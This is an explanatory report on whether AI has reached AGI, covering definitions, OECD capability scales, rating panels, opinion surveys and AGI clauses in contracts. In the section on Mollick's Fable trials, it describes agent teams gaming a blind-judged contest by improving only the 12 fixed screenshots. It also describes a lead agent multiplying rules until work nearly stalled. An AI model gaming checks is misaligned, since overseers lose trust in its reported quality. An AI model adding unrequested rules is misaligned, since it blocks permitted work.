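Whether one missing ability is decisive can depend on how "general" is defined. Bakshi defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use skills in any domain, which makes learning essential. The writer Robin Sloan, quoted by Willison (2026), contrasts general systems with those trained for a particular purpose, such as the Go program AlphaGo. No single ability is essential on that reading. In the discussion at Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), one reader compares human intelligence to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a game. Chess, football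 and solitaire are all games, but it is hard to name a feature that every game shares. If "general" works the same way, lacking one ability does not by definition rule out general intelligence. *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly describes human-level intelligence as a "grab bag" of abilities, so that AI has it in one sense and lacks it in another.

Experiments should determine whether a task requires a particular ability. Burnell and colleagues say that a system that lags behind people in any of the ten faculties they list cannot match the generality of human intelligence, but they treat the effect on real work as a separate question. They expect that a system that cannot plan will struggle with long tasks, and that one with poor social understanding will do badly in complex dealings with people.

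Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence *is* here*, points out that current products surround the model with software for planning, memory, running code and checking results, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that such software can hide a weakness without removing it. For example, a search tool can find facts in a database, but it cannot replace learning from experience. A tester can settle this for a particular system by giving it tasks long enough to expose any weakness the software hides.

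The table applies these questions to five abilities, using the Levels of AGI definition of "general". The last two columns are judgements, not measurements.

| Ability | Part of "general"? | Do non-physical tasks need it? | Can another component supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting learning | Yes, as learning new skills | Most jobs do, but many short tasks don't | Saved notes can for many facts, but perhaps not for skills |
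| Knowing when to ask for help | Yes | Most unsupervised work does | Partly, where software can check the answer |
| Sight | Not by name | Many do, including much work on a screen | Partly, through text descriptions |
| Goals of its own | No, autonomy is a separate scale | Few do, since most workers receive their goals from others | Yes, a user can set them |
| Movement | No | No | Yes, a robot could |

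Of the abilities that current systems lack, lasting learning therefore has the strongest case for being decisive. A missing ability should keep a system off a level if it makes the system fail too many of that level's tasks, even with the system's usual software. A tester can check this without deciding what is essential to intelligence. Under a floor rule, however, falling short on any ability in the battery keeps a system off the level, so the tester has to justify each ability before including it.

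### Moving the goalposts

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse critics of moving the goalposts. Mindplex's *Turing's Ghost in the Machine* (2026) describes how critics dismissed computer chess as brute calculation, then called language models parrots when the models wrote poetry and passed law exams. Belkin compares this to the reactions to Copernicus and Darwin, and suggests that critics resist AI because it too makes people seem less special.

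Quattrociocchi and colleagues make the opposite accusation. They say that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that people announcing its arrival have weakened the term. They support this with Legg and Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence. But that definition is a weighted average, so a single missing ability doesn't automatically disqualify a system. Early definitions of AGI also varied too much for either side to claim that its standard is the original one.

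Changing a standard can be reasonable. Many people once expected a machine to need general intelligence to beat the world chess champion. Deep Blue won without it, so dropping chess as a test corrected a mistake. A new requirement is more suspect when a critic adds it only after a system has met the old ones, cannot name a task the system will fail without it, or would not apply it to people. Marcus's bet with Brundage avoids the problem of late additions because they agreed on the ten tasks three years before the deadline.

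*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that a ladder such as Levels of AGI makes it harder to shift the criteria, because the question no longer depends on a single threshold. But Levels of AGI has no set procedure for revising the levels or their tests. A tester can reduce this problem by publishing the required abilities before testing and rescoring earlier systems after any change.

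### Whether human standards are unfair to machines

Chen and colleagues think some requirements are biased towards people. An octopus can control its eight arms independently, and nobody considers people less intelligent because they can't. But as Daniel Story points out on Daily Nous, Chen and colleagues also start from the tasks people can do. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects to any definition based on such tasks, because people vary widely and there is no agreed set of tasks on which to compare them. These are good reasons not to treat "human-level" as a measure of general intelligence. A ladder based on human percentiles can still use human tasks, as long as the tester states which tasks and which people.

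A reader of Leiter Reports sees a bias in the other direction. AI systems have far more data, memory and energy than any person, so the reader suggests comparing them with people who have the same resources. The reader likens doing otherwise to firing a cannonball and claiming to have achieved flight. Matching resources would be a sensible way to compare efficiency, but a capability level describes what a system can do, regardless of the resources it uses.

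Chen and colleagues complain that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than they demand from AI. The philosopher Tim Maudlin offers a better reason to treat machines and people differently. He replies on Daily Nous that it matters how a system produces its answers. In principle, an enormous table with a reply to every possible message could pass any typed test without being intelligent. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, adds that engineers build language models to show the signs of intelligence that such tests look for. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that the known workings of a language model already explain its behaviour, so there is no need to assume intelligence. This argument seems too strong, because a complete explanation of the brain would then also count against human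 intelligence.

Maudlin's point about evidence also matters for measuring performance. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* points out that tests for people are designed on the assumption that the test-taker has not memorised large parts of the internet. One skill is also a poorer guide to others in AI than in people. So if an AI system has passed the bar exam, a law firm should separately test whether the system can remember next week what a client said today, but the firm need not expect it to remember more than a graduate would.

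## Placement by expert judgement

There are few good tests of AI for some abilities, such as creativity and social skill. Some tests also stop being informative once systems get nearly everything right, as happened with ARC-AGI-3. In both cases, a tester who needs a rating has to rely on experts' judgement.

The largest exercise of this kind comes from the OECD, which has long compared people's skills across countries. *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (2025) rates AI in nine domains, each on a five-level scale. Experts spent five years developing the scales, and 25 other researchers reviewed them in late 2024. The OECD also drafted a tenth scale, for consciousness, but left it out.

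### The OECD's nine scales

Level 1 on each scale covers problems that AI has already solved, and level 5 means matching every aspect of the human ability. The scale for knowledge, learning and memory runs as follows:

| Level | What the system can do | Typical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Store and retrieve structured information | Accounting, managing schedules |
| 2 | Search loosely organised information | Online shopping, planning a trip |
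| 3 | Extract meaning from huge datasets and apply it to new situations, but not learn in real time | Writing stories, programming |
| 4 | Learn step by step from the world and other agents, noticing gaps in its knowledge | Housework, supporting elderly people |
| 5 | Combine many kinds of knowledge, learning and memory as flexibly as a person | Scientific research, arguing legal cases |

Ideally, the OECD would have given people and AI systems the same tests, but no such tests exist for many abilities, so the experts used whatever evidence they could find and filled the gaps with their own judgement. They then looked for the highest level at which any AI performed robustly and reliably.

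| Domain | Level in November 2024 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Language | About 3 | Benchmarks for about 20 types of language task |
| Social interaction | 2 | Analysis of well-known systems |
| Problem solving | 1 to 3, depending on the aspect | Benchmarks and example systems |
| Creativity | Up to 3 | Examples of what systems have produced |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 to 3 | Three benchmarks, with each question rated for difficulty |
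| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Analysis of how systems are designed |
| Vision | 3 | 120 applications and 32 component skills |
| Manipulation of objects | 2 | 11 benchmark tasks |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Published research, workshops and interviews |

To match AI vision to a level, for example, the experts took 120 applications from a database of more than 600, favouring those that worked reliably. Half were at level 2, many were at levels 1 and 3, and only three were at level 4. The experts also rated 32 component skills, using published research, a survey of computer scientists and answers from ChatGPT-4o. Both exercises indicated that level 3 was the highest level with robust performance.

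Matching a system to a level is harder when the level's description combines abilities that the system has to different degrees. The OECD judged that language models could handle problems stated in everyday language, a level 3 ability, but could reliably solve only the kinds of problem found at level 1. It placed both ChatGPT-4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO at level 2 for social interaction, although ChatGPT-4o had the better social memory and AIBO had a body and a basic identity.

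The scales also assume that a system at one level can do everything at the levels below. Uneven systems can break that assumption. AI has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is surely scientific research, a level 5 task on the knowledge scale. Yet current models are still poor at learning from experience, which level 4 requires.

### What merging the levels would lose

The OECD gives no overall level. Problem solving has no single rating, and the other eight abilities average about 2.6 if metacognition counts as 2.5. That average would not describe any actual system, because the ratings are for the state of the art across the whole field. For example, the language rating comes from chatbots and the manipulation rating from robots such as factory arms.

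An average would also hide which abilities fall short of what a particular task requires. The OECD tentatively estimates that adapting lessons to different pupils requires level 5 in language, level 4 in problem solving and level 5 in social interaction. In the 2024 ratings, AI was two levels short in language and three levels short in social interaction. Someone deciding what to automate, or what to improve next, needs to see those gaps separately.

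In 2026 the OECD combined the domains into an index of how close AI is to meeting each occupation's requirements. But *The OECD AI exposure measure* found that some occupations were most exposed to language and reasoning systems and others to robots and machine vision. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* gives the example of a data entry keyer and a warehouse worker, who could both count as highly exposed for different reasons.

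The OECD suggests level 5 on all nine scales as a possible benchmark for human-level general intelligence. This is a floor rule, and because two of the scales concern robots, a language model alone could not meet it.

The published levels are now badly out of date. The OECD planned to release its first update at the start of 2026 and to survey experts monthly. Its *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* still described the indicators as a beta version and made updating them a priority for the year. The OECD does not appear to have published revised levels since.

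### One informed tester

Mollick's trials of Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 were much quicker and more current. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, defined AGI as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do on a computer. This definition corresponds to at least Level 2 (Competent) on the Levels of AGI scale, and perhaps a higher level, depending on who counts as an expert.

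Mollick first asked Fable to make the most impressive thing it could to show readers. Using only code, it made a video with a twist ending, which he considered to be of human-expert quality. He then asked it to turn a tiny USB keyboard into a games console. Fable read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard and wrote six games, without help and on the first try.

Mollick also asked for a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of the owner's time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments were planning. It read public agendas from 201 cities and counties to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students, but stopped the trial before finding out whether Fable could run the business. Fable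 estimated that the business had a 20% to 40% chance of success.

The other two trials appear in 新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese account of how Fable wrote itself an 87,500-word rulebook. On first reading, Mollick thought Fable's research paper on entrepreneurship exceeded what he expects of a second-year doctoral student. But Fable answered every criticism by adding another analysis and never cut anything, so the paper grew to 182 pages.

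The rulebook came from a project to build 3D worlds. Teams of Fable agents made 328 of them in two days, but the quality varied and the teams repeated one another's ideas. Three teams separately built a cyclone of animals, one of reindeer, one of manta rays and one of storks. Mollick told the teams to stop building new worlds and polish the existing ones.

The agents turned polishing into a contest in which a new version had to beat the old one on 12 fixed screenshots, with AI judges voting blind. Teams soon learned to improve only what those screenshots showed. The lead agent banned this and tightened the rules. By the next morning the rulebook had 84 sections, and twelve days later it had 204. A new world then needed three approvals, which took about a day, and output fell from hundreds of worlds a day to about a dozen. Mollick had a second team of Fable agents review the process as consultants,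 and output recovered to more than 30 a day with most of the quality checks still in place.

Mollick pointed out that if creating bureaucracy meant failing a test of general intelligence, many people would fail too, and that the instruction to polish had been vague. The more serious failure was that none of the agents identified the problem. On almost every project, Fable used critics or fact-checkers, which found and fixed faults, but none checked whether the work had become too long, too repetitive or no fun. Mollick had to raise this himself, as he had with the joyless first version of the Auden course.

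These failures of taste and judgement are why the verdict was "almost" AGI. The evidence for the strengths is also weaker than it looks, because MBA students and second-year doctoral students are still learning their fields, and doing better than they do doesn't show that a system matches most experts. Mollick also chose the tasks and judged the results himself, and he didn't have human experts do the same work. The education writer Stephen Downes, commenting on Mollick's post, found the demonstration convincing but couldn't afford to repeat it, so he had to assume the account was honest.

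Still, short tasks would probably miss the problem the trials found with the rulebook, because it took days to develop and each new rule presumably looked reasonable when an agent added it.

### How judgement goes wrong

Impressive results in one area can raise a rater's opinion of everything else. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike reported that army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence, leadership and character agreed too closely to be believable. He called this a halo. The error matters more when a system's abilities are uneven. Good presentation has a similar effect. Graders in the consultants experiment preferred AI-assisted recommendations even when the answers were wrong. The OECD adds that people tend to see social responsiveness in AI systems that don't have it.

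Testers also choose tasks from fields they know. Turner (2026), in *Do something interesting with Fable 5.2*, adapted Mollick's first prompt for a newsletter that covers biology and got a working demonstration of DNA sequencing on the first attempt, but warned that Fable's safety restrictions would probably block real biological work. A tester who set only business tasks would not have run into those restrictions. A tester's judgement also depends on how hard the tasks are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, found the model no better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes but recommended it for hard, complex or long tasks.

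Testers need to know a field to judge work in it, so telling them to avoid familiar subjects would make their judgements worse. It is better to recruit people from different fields and assign each of them abilities to test.

Level descriptions also go out of date. The OECD's example of a level 5 task for metacognition is finding a computer file whose name refers to an eclipse and emailing it to someone called Jason. This task now seems easy for agents that complete most tasks on a demanding computer-use test.

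Informal labels can change meaning without anyone revising them. In April 2025, Mollick described OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 as a form of "Jagged AGI" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Nineteen months later, he gave the same label to the far more capable Fable 5.2.

### Running a panel

A panel can avoid many of these errors if it agrees on its procedure before anyone sees the system. It first needs a written description of each level, with several example tasks. Where a description covers abilities that a system may have to different degrees, such as understanding a problem and solving it, the raters should score them separately.

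Raters test the same configuration of the system and record a level and their reasons for each ability. They do this before talking to one another because the first or most senior speaker can sway the rest. After discussing the evidence, they rate the system again in private, and the panel publishes both rounds of ratings. The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, uses similar rounds of private judgement.

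Some raters should be assigned to look for failures. Willison quotes Mollick's 2024 advice to keep an "impossibility list" of things AI cannot quite do and to retry them on each new model. These raters should also report how many tasks they tried, since a long enough search will find failures in any system or person.

Raters have less room for interpretation when they judge specific test questions than when they judge a general description. For the OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023), experts judged in 2021 whether computers could solve questions from a survey of adults' skills. They concluded that AI could outperform 90% of adults in literacy and 57% to 88% in numeracy. The wide range for numeracy suggests that expert estimates can be imprecise even when the experts see the actual questions.

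### Five raters, one profile and three levels

Suppose five raters place a system on the Levels of AGI ladder and give these ratings after discussion:

| Ability | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Coding | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Writing | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Noticing its own mistakes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Learning from experience | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
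| **Overall level** | **3** | **3** | **2** | **1** | **2** |

Five raters form ten pairs, so there are 50 comparisons across the five abilities. The raters agree in 46 of them, or 92%. Some of that agreement could be luck, and a statistic called Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Of the 25 ratings, 36% are 4s, 24% are 3s, 20% are 2s and 20% are 1s. The chance that two ratings drawn at random match is 0.36² + 0.24² + 0.20² + 0.20², or about 0.27. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27), or about 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This version of kappa counts a disagreement between levels 3 and 4 as heavily as one between 1 and 4, so a panel with many one-level disagreements should use a weighted version. A high kappa doesn't show that the raters are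 right, because they may all have seen the same misleading demonstration.

On the overall level, only two of the ten pairs agree. The raters have the same view of the system but combine the ratings differently:

- **A** averages the five ratings, gets 2.8 and rounds up to 3.
- **B** takes the level that more than half of the abilities reach, which is 3.
- **C** requires 80% of the abilities to reach the level, which gives 2.
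- **D** uses the weakest ability, which gives 1.
- **E** also uses the weakest ability, but leaves out learning from experience as not essential to generality, which gives 2.

The panel should agree on an aggregation rule before testing and apply it to the median rating for each ability, rather than vote on the overall level. A vote would not help much, because the median answer, Level 2, would hide why the raters disagreed. More testing would not settle their disagreement. A fixed rule is especially important if a contract depends on the answer.

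Disagreements about a single ability need different treatment. If the ratings for noticing mistakes had been 1, 1, 3, 3 and 3, the raters might have set different tasks or read the description differently. They could share their evidence, try some new tasks together and rate the ability again. If at least four of the five raters then agreed on a level, the panel could publish that level. Otherwise, it could publish the range of ratings with the reasons on each side.

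## What surveys say about whether current AI is already AGI

Most people who answer surveys about AI have not tested any systems, as a rating panel would, so their answers reflect what they believe about AI and how they use the word "AGI". In two 2023 polls, American adults could answer that AGI already existed, and between 21% and 30% did, depending on the poll and the way of counting. More recent polls have mostly covered other questions. Surveys of AI researchers are usually about when AGI will arrive, and respondents can answer without saying what today's systems lack.

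### Two polls of the American public

The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research group, runs the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, describe a one-off supplement to the survey that 1,099 US adults answered between May and July 2023. Respondents guessed how many years it would take to create "the first artificial general intelligence". They could enter a number, say that it already existed, or say that it never would, but could not answer "not sure". Pauketat and colleagues left the term undefined because they wanted people's reactions to the words themselves.

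Secondary reports of the survey in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) differ on what share of respondents said that AGI already existed. BroBible, repeating a New Scientist report, gives 30%, while the AI company OwnYourAI gives 19%. The paper's text gives no percentage, only a median estimate of two years until AGI among respondents who didn't answer "never".

The 30% figure is much more credible than the 19% figure. OwnYourAI gives the same 19% for AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence, and labels it a "median across categories", so it is not a result for AGI specifically. It may come from the 18.8% who said, in answer to a different question, that some existing AI was sentient. The median estimates also fit 30% better. For sentient AI, 20% said that it already existed and the median estimate for its arrival was five years, so a median of two years for AGI suggests that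 more than 20% thought AGI already existed. Pauketat, Ladak and colleagues have published the raw responses, from which readers can calculate the exact share.

BroBible's account is misleading in two other ways. It describes AGI as able to perform any task a human can, but respondents saw no such definition. It also gives the sample as 3,500 people, the total for three rounds of the survey, but only the 1,099 people in the supplement answered the question about AGI.

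The other poll came from the research company Public First. Dupont, Wride and colleagues (2023), in *What does the public think about AI?*, asked 2,052 US adults in March 2023 when a "human level" AGI would arrive. They put the share who thought AGI had already arrived at 28% in their summary but 21% in the main text.

The higher AGI figure, 28%, probably leaves out people who answered "don't know". Dupont and colleagues also give two figures, 19% and 26%, for the share who saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction, and say that the higher one covers only people with an opinion. If the AGI figures differ for the same reason, a quarter of respondents (1 − 21/28) answered "don't know". In the UK version of the poll, Public First found that people on average expected human-level AGI between 2030 and 2039.

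### What respondents meant by AGI

Many respondents evidently understood AGI as something easier to achieve than human-level AI, so these results don't show that a quarter of Americans thought AI could do everything a person can. In the AIMS supplement, the median forecast was two years for AGI but five for "human-level AI" and five for superintelligence. Researchers often use the first two terms for much the same thing and treat superintelligence as a further step. The questionnaire did little to clarify the terms. Before the forecasting questions, it asked about banning "artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans", which could suggest that some AGI is not smarter than humans.

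Dupont and colleagues also asked people which abilities would make an AI as intelligent as a person. The most common answers were holding a conversation (47%), being creative (43%) and discovering a new scientific idea (40%). ChatGPT already met the conversation standard in 2023, when Agüera y Arcas and Norvig used a similar one to argue that chatbots were AGIs. Someone who says that AGI exists because they think conversation is enough may therefore have an accurate idea of what chatbots can do.

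Much of the public doesn't understand technical terms about AI. In April 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 34% of Americans could correctly identify "LLM" as the abbreviation for large language model. Even among daily AI users, only 41% could. People also associate the word "AI" with different things. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked US adults which technology they thought of first, 8% named robots or science fiction and 6% named generative AI or language models.

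A pollster can avoid the problem by asking about particular abilities. In July 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,110 US citizens how AI compared with people at answering three kinds of question.

| Questions that require | AI is better | AI is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 44% | 18% |
| Complex reasoning | 33% | 28% |
| Creativity | 25% | 37% |

These results are more informative than a single figure for AGI because they show that the public also sees AI's abilities as uneven, but they don't measure those abilities. People who used AI a lot were more likely to say it was better at all three, perhaps because they knew it better or because people who are impressed by AI use it more. The poll also predates GPT-6 Astra and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

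### What researchers have been asked

No 2026 survey seems to ask AI researchers directly whether AGI already exists. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A researcher could hold that view whether or not they think AGI has arrived. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey of more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries, but the question it discusses is what worried them most about AI. *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* (Brandt and Segal) reports foreign policy experts' views on the world in 2035.

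People sometimes treat an older survey as an answer to whether current AI is already AGI. A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published the survey in 2025, and 76% of its 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

That question was about a method, so a researcher who expected a new technique to produce AGI within three years would have given the same answer as one who thought AGI was impossible. The result suggests that few respondents believed AGI had already arrived, since someone who did would hardly have called the method unlikely to produce it. But they were judging the systems of early 2025, and developers have since released several generations of better ones.

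In the best-known surveys, researchers predict when AI will reach a given milestone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such work, reports that the median researcher in 2023 gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047, compared with 2060 in a similar survey a year earlier. The 2023 survey defined the term to mean that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This standard is far stricter than Competent AGI on the Levels of AGI ladder, so a researcher could answer "2047" and still consistently believe that today's systems have reached a general level.

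Even when a survey defines its terms, the wording of a question can affect the answers. The same survey asked other researchers when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Their median date for a 50% chance was 2116, 69 years later than the median date for every task, although an occupation consists of tasks.

### How the question changes the answer

An invented example shows how much a headline figure can depend on the definition and on whether people may say that they don't know. Suppose that 1,000 people have these views:

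- 100 think AI can do every task a person can.
- 250 think AI matches most people at most tasks done on a computer, but can't do everything.
- 350 think AI falls short of both standards.
- 300 have no view.

One pollster defines AGI as AI that can do every task a person can, and another as AI that matches most people at most computer tasks. If a survey doesn't offer "not sure" as an option, people without a view might split evenly between yes and no.

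| Definition of AGI | "Not sure" offered | "Not sure" not offered |
|---|---|---|
| Does every task a person can | 10% say AGI exists | 25% |
| Matches most people at most computer tasks | 35% | 50% |

One newspaper could report that a tenth of people think AGI is here and another that half do, without anyone having changed their mind.

Real respondents may not split evenly. When the AIMS researchers asked whether any existing AI was sentient, 18.8% said yes and 39.0% were not sure. When they asked how many years it would take for AI to become sentient and didn't offer "not sure", 20.0% said that it already was. Removing the option hardly changed the share who said AI was already sentient, presumably because most of the unsure people guessed a future date.

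Leaving unsure people out of the percentages has a larger effect and would raise the 18.8% to 31%. (This assumes that the paper's 24.2% for "no" is a misprint for 42.2%, since the answers otherwise don't add up to 100%.) The 18.8% and 31% resemble the 19% and 30% reported for AGI, but this is probably a coincidence, because the AGI question had no "not sure" answers to leave out.

Leaving out a "not sure" option can also create a false trend. In the 2023 AIMS supplement, 48.9% said that AI development was too fast and 18.6% were not sure. In October 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64% said it was too fast, with almost everyone else choosing "about right" or "too slow". Excluding the people who were not sure, the 2023 figure would have been 60%, so much of the apparent 15-point rise could come from the difference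 in answer options.

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read. In the AIMS supplement, 71.0% agreed with a statement supporting government regulation to slow AI development, and 36.7% agreed with a statement opposing it. These figures add up to more than 100%, so some people probably agreed with both. A poll that asks people whether they agree or disagree that "AGI already exists" is therefore likely to find more people who say it exists than a poll that asks them to choose between "AGI exists" and "AGI does not exist yet".

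The result also depends on who replies. In the main AIMS survey of 2023, 25.6% of people aged 18 to 35 thought some AI was already sentient, compared with 10.7% of those aged 55 or older. Pollsters can correct for age by weighting the answers, but they can't easily correct for opinions about AI. If 20% of researchers thought AGI existed and they were twice as likely as their colleagues to answer a survey, 33% of respondents would say it existed.

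Researchers sometimes decline surveys because of the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to take part in the 2023 survey of researchers after reading the questions, many of which seemed to assume that AI threatens humanity's existence. About 20,000 people were invited, and 2,778 (about 14%) took part. The sample could also be skewed the other way, toward people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve, since they may be more willing to answer.

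Timing probably matters too, but its effect is hard to separate from other factors. Public First's US poll ran from 8 to 19 March 2023, and OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, so early and late respondents had seen different evidence. Support for a ban on developing sentient AI was 61.5% in the main AIMS survey of 2023 and 69.5% in the supplement later that year. News in between may have changed people's minds, but the supplement also included more questions about the dangers of AI, which could have made respondents more cautious.

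### What opinion can settle

Majority opinion is a poor guide to what a system can do, even when the facts are old and well known. In Public First's 2023 poll, only 54% of Americans thought AI could play chess at a human level, though Deep Blue had beaten the world champion 26 years earlier.

Experts know more, but they can be just as divided about things nobody has tested yet. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 survey about the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems that includes the Riemann hypothesis. One quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one by 2040, and another quarter gave only 30%. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came the following year. The survey was useful evidence of how uncertain experts were before the proof, but after that, people could check the proof to find out whether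 AI could solve one of these problems.

Surveys are much better at showing how people use the word "AGI", and how far they disagree, than at showing whether current AI qualifies. To find out why people disagree, a pollster could first ask whether a named system can do certain things, such as learn a new job over a month, and then ask whether the respondent would call it AGI. If people agree about the system's abilities but not about the label, they disagree about the word, and more testing won't resolve that. If they disagree about its abilities, testers can look for the answer. The pollster should allow "not sure" for both questions and include an invented term to see how many people claim to know it. The 2023 AIMS survey, for example, asked whether people had heard of a "singular classifier".

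## Who is entitled to certify a level

No organisation has general authority to certify that an AI system is AGI or has reached any other level. Anyone can publish a placement, but nobody else has to accept it. Who decides matters more when money depends on the decision, as it did for several years under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft.

Certifying a level requires the authority to define it, to measure whether a system has reached it, and to attach consequences, such as ending a licence. Each needs a different basis. Defining the level requires the consent of the people the definition will bind, because no experiment can show whether "most tasks" should mean 51% or 95%. Measuring requires skill and access to the system. Attaching consequences requires a contract or a law.

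### The OpenAI–Microsoft agreement

OpenAI's early licences to Microsoft covered only technology that fell short of AGI, because AGI was considered too important to belong to one company and was meant to benefit everyone. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* reports that the companies' 36-page contract of 2019 used the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work. That definition doesn't specify which work, which people or what test. OpenAI's board had the authority to decide when a system met it.

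Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report by The Information that a later agreement, from 2023, added a financial test: OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. Profits are easier to count than "economically valuable work" but a poor measure of generality. A narrow system could earn that much, and a general one might not if competitors sold something similar for less. Someone would also have had to judge whether the systems could generate the money before they had done so.

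This arrangement gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early, and Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI would do so. eDiscovery Today's *Definition of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had considered invoking the clause on the basis of an AI coding agent. It also describes a dispute inside OpenAI over an unpublished paper, "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities". Sources said the paper's specific claims about future abilities could have made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI later. If so, the contract gave OpenAI a reason to keep its levels vague.

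OpenAI (2025) announced in October that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The announcement didn't specify who would serve on the panel, who would choose them, what access they would have or what standard of proof they would apply. The panel would act only after OpenAI declared AGI, so it could stop a premature declaration but not prevent a late one.

The answer mattered less by then, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 even if the models reached AGI. In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement (OpenAI, 2026) that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it had not changed. Two months later, the companies replaced the remaining terms that depended on AGI with fixed dates.

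| Period | Who would decide | What depended on AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2025 | OpenAI's board | Whether Microsoft's licence covered a system |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | OpenAI, with a panel to verify | The end of OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft, the end of Microsoft's exclusive rights, and the end of its access to confidential research methods (or 2030, if earlier) |
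| Since April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing in the announced terms: the licence runs through 2032 and the payments through 2030 |

OpenAI (2026) described the April payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and gave simplicity and predictability as reasons for the new agreement. It didn't mention AGI or the panel. Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later confirmed that AGI was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement. The companies may have had other commercial reasons for the change, but they had the most direct stake in an official finding of AGI and chose to rely on a date instead.

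The panel never announced a finding. According to The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, Altman said "we built AGI" on a podcast in late 2025, while the panel clause was in force. The February statement treated the matter as still open, so his remark evidently didn't count as a declaration under the contract.

OpenAI's executives have since given different answers in public. In September 2026, Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era, but when one asked whether this was a formal announcement, he called AGI more of a "spiritual" concept. Huxiu reports that Altman had said a week earlier that OpenAI was not quite there, but that by the end of the year it would have an internal system he would call AGI. Around the same time, the chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that OpenAI was 80% of the way there. All three presumably had better access to OpenAI's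 systems than any outside tester, so access alone doesn't produce agreement.

Another large contract may still depend on a capability milestone. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report that $35 billion of Amazon's planned investment would depend on OpenAI going public or reaching an AGI milestone. The filings include a milestone that would oblige Amazon to invest within five business days, though Altman has denied that it is AGI. GeekWire found that the definition was redacted, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI has met the milestone.

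### Musk's lawsuits

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a competing AI company, asked a California state court in February 2024 to rule that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence (*Complaint*, 2024). He also asked for the same ruling on Q*, a rumoured OpenAI project, while admitting that it was "not clear what Q* is".

Musk's lawyers relied largely on exam results. They cited GPT-4's 90th-percentile score on the bar exam, its 99th-percentile score on a test of verbal reasoning, and its 77% on an exam for wine waiters. Martínez later found that the bar exam percentile held only against the weaker February candidates. The lawyers also quoted Microsoft researchers who had called GPT-4 an "early (yet still incomplete)" version of AGI. All this was weak evidence under the charter's definition, because exams are not economically valuable work, and a system that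 the researchers themselves called incomplete has not obviously outperformed people at most of that work.

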